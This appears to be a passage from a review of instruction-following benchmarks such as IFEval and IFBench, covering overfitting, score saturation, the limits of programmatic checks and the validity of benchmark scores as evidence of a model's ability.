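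Programs that check more complicated tasks can be much less reliable. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such errors, describes a programming benchmark on which running 80 times as many tests lowered scores by up to 29%. On another, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the base-model answers that stricter tests rejected, but inspection suggested that only about half of these were wrong, so stricter tests can also make mistakes. IFEval's flaws show that even simple programs, such as those that count words, need checking by hand.

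### Does the skill extend to new constraints?

In mid-2025, many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some with only 2 billion parameters. But strong models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 constraint types rather than learning a general skill.

Developers certainly trained models for this kind of task. Pyatkin and colleagues note that developers usually improved instruction following by generating training examples for it, and NVIDIA's report on Nemotron-4 340B describes taking the constraints from IFEval's own list. But the gap between IFEval and IFBench scores doesn't prove overfitting, because IFBench's constraints are also harder. Even for a model trained on neither constraint, keeping a ratio of two declarative sentences to every question would be harder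 than adding a title.

Training experiments distinguish better between the two explanations. Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu 3 8B on 29 constraint types that appear in neither IFEval nor IFBench, then repeated the training with 5, 10, 15, 20 or all 25 of IFEval's types added. The IFEval score was highest with all 25, but the IFBench score changed little, so practice on IFEval's own types did little to improve performance on other types.

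They also varied the numbers in the constraints. For instance, they trained one model on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested it on limits of 1 to 20. It consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the test's numbers. Training on a wider range that included the test's numbers worked about as well as training on those numbers alone, and often better. So a model can learn to follow a limit of 30 sentences without fully learning to follow a limit of 10.

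Leaving the whole category of length or keyword constraints out of training noticeably lowered the IFEval score. Leaving out the letter-case or layout category made almost no difference, perhaps because Tülu already met 83% of the case constraints and 94% of the layout ones before this training.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*. They used DPO to train two small models on examples built from 433 of IFEval's prompts, then tested them on the other 108. They also tested the models on IFBench and on FollowBench, which includes constraints on content, style and situation that a program can't easily check.

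| Model | IFEval, unseen prompts | IFBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2 → 90.7 | 26.5 → 32.0 | 50.9 → 55.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6 → 88.0 | 22.5 → 36.4 | 51.5 → 55.1 |

Overfitting could explain why Qwen gained 19.5 points on IFEval but only 5.5 on IFBench, but not why Llama improved more on IFBench than on IFEval. Training on familiar constraints can therefore improve performance on new ones, though not reliably. Both models ended near 90% on IFEval but failed almost two-thirds of IFBench's prompts.

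### Can the benchmarks still separate leading models?

IFEval scores no longer separate leading models from medium-sized open ones. In June 2026, LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, ranked Qwen3.5 27B, a medium-sized open model, first among 64 models with 95.0%. That is within the margin of error of the 95.9% that Dong and colleagues measured for GPT-5 in 2025.

IFBench's position is less clear. In May 2026, Ai2 argued that it was still useful, although most tests in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index stop separating models within about six months. Five weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench from the index because it "no longer distinguishes frontier models sufficiently". The company still runs the test and publishes the results separately.

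IFBench still separates some strong models. In Ai2's figures from May, GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%, below the best Grok models but well above the leading Claude models. The gap of about 25 points between Grok and Claude is far too large to be noise. But the test can't rank the top three models, which are less than half a point apart. It also can't identify the most capable models overall, since Claude Opus 4.7 ranked near the top of the Intelligence Index in May despite its low IFBench score.

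The best scores have also nearly stopped rising. Grok 4.20 had scored 82.9% by May, and in November the record listed by Artificial Analysis was only 0.4 points higher, despite many new releases. Developers may no longer train for this skill, or some of the remaining questions may be faulty or nearly impossible. Reviewing the questions that every leading model fails would help show which.

### Do the checks cover what people ask for?

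Pyatkin and colleagues collected constraints for IFBench by asking people who use language models which constraints they had tried, and wrote others themselves to cover basic skills. They kept only those that a short Python program could check. They acknowledge that many constraints from real users can't be checked this way, and that some of their own may seem contrived.

*Harness-IF* (2026) tests whether AI coding agents follow rules for how they should work. Programs alone could decide only 13.3% of its verdicts, and the rest needed an LLM judge. A benchmark that kept only what programs could decide would ignore most of the rules. That share would be different for other kinds of work.

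Other benchmarks start from what people really ask for. Dong and colleagues reviewed 36 benchmarks of instruction following, including these three:

| Benchmark | Source of the instructions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| WildIFEval | requests from Chatbot Arena | 11,813 |
| RealInstruct | conversations that ChatGPT users shared online | 302 |
| AgentIF | 50 real tasks for AI agents | 707 |

Yoon and colleagues explain that AdvancedIF's expert-written criteria cover complex single requests, instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, and instructions in a system prompt. Like IFEval, the benchmark has one score for meeting every criterion and another for the share of criteria met.

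These tests come closer to ordinary use, but they are less exact. WildIFEval, for example, relies on an LLM judge, and even strong judges miss violations. A judge can assess nearly everything users want, but less reliably than a program, which can check a small part of it with certainty. Using both therefore makes more sense than choosing one.

Some checkable constraints also require things that a model would do anyway. Many models would write more than 400 words in a blog post without being told to. *Harness-IF* tested for this by separately scoring the rules that went against models' usual habits. All 12 models were less accurate on those rules than they were overall, by an average of 5.8 points.

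Two models with the same IFEval score could differ in how much they respond to instructions. Researchers could measure this by removing each constraint from its prompt and running the check on the answer anyway. Suppose a model passes 90% of the checks with the constraints and 40% without them. Adding the constraints gained it 50 of a possible 60 percentage points, or 83%. If another model also passes 90% with the constraints but 70% without them, adding them gained it only 20 of a possible 30 points, or 67%.

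### "This model follows instructions"

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of validity, and a test can have either without the other. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. It has criterion validity if its results agree with an outcome people care about, as when an aptitude test predicts performance at work.

Kearns argues that AI researchers often treat a benchmark score as if it were the ability itself. Users care whether a model can do the mathematics they need, not how it does on a particular mathematics test. Likewise, "this model follows instructions" is a claim about an ability, and a constraint score is only one piece of evidence for it.

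In ordinary speech, following instructions means doing the task, meeting the stated conditions, and knowing whose instructions take priority when they conflict. IFEval and IFBench test only the stated conditions that a program can check, so the reply `<<Riddle>> Bananas.` can get full marks.

Yoon and colleagues' training experiments show how far a model's score can diverge from its ability to follow instructions. Training on checks alone led to higher IFBench scores than CALIF, their method for protecting quality. But when they compared the two versions' answers to IFBench's prompts, the CALIF version won 1,065 comparisons, tied 213 and lost 222.

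Kearns suggests combining many benchmarks so that each one's faults matter less. That works if the faults are unrelated, but neither IFEval nor IFBench measures whether an answer is useful, and averaging their scores doesn't fix that. Adding a different kind of test, such as AdvancedIF, would help more.

Stronger evidence of construct validity would come from comparing several tests on the same models. If IFEval, IFBench and AdvancedIF all measure instruction following, their scores should correlate more closely with each other than any of them does with, say, scores on a science exam. IFBench may not meet this condition, because it shares about three-quarters of its variance with a factor common to ten very different benchmarks.

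A score's criterion validity, meaning how well it predicts an outcome, depends on the outcome. Instruction-following scores predict user votes well across a wide range of models but much less well among the leading ones, partly because the leading models' scores are so close together. If a company's software rejects any product description over 200 characters, a program that counts characters measures almost exactly what the company needs.

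A company in that position would do better to write its own test than to rely on IFEval. If a model passes 300 prompts drawn at random from the company's real requests without failing any, its true failure rate is probably below 1%. This follows from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of trials to get an approximate upper limit with 95% confidence. After 100 prompts without a failure, the limit would be 3%.

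The table sorts common claims about a model by whether a high score on IFEval or IFBench supports them.

| Claim about the model | Does a high score support it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| It passed most of these checks | Yes | – |
| It would score about as well on new prompts of the same kind | Yes, within the margin of error, if it hasn't trained on the test prompts | – |
| It is better than a model that scores 2 points lower | Only with other evidence | a comparison prompt by prompt |
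| It will pass every time, however the user words the request | Only with other evidence | repeated and reworded prompts |
| It can handle unfamiliar constraints | Only with other evidence | constraint types that it hasn't practiced |
| It will meet a company's format rules | Only with other evidence | a test on the company's own requests |
| It follows instructions in general | Only with other evidence | real requests, expert criteria and conflicting instructions |
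| Its answers are correct and useful | No | tests that judge the content |
| People will prefer it to a similarly capable model | No | blind votes |
| It is safe | No | tests of harmful requests, needless refusal and honesty |
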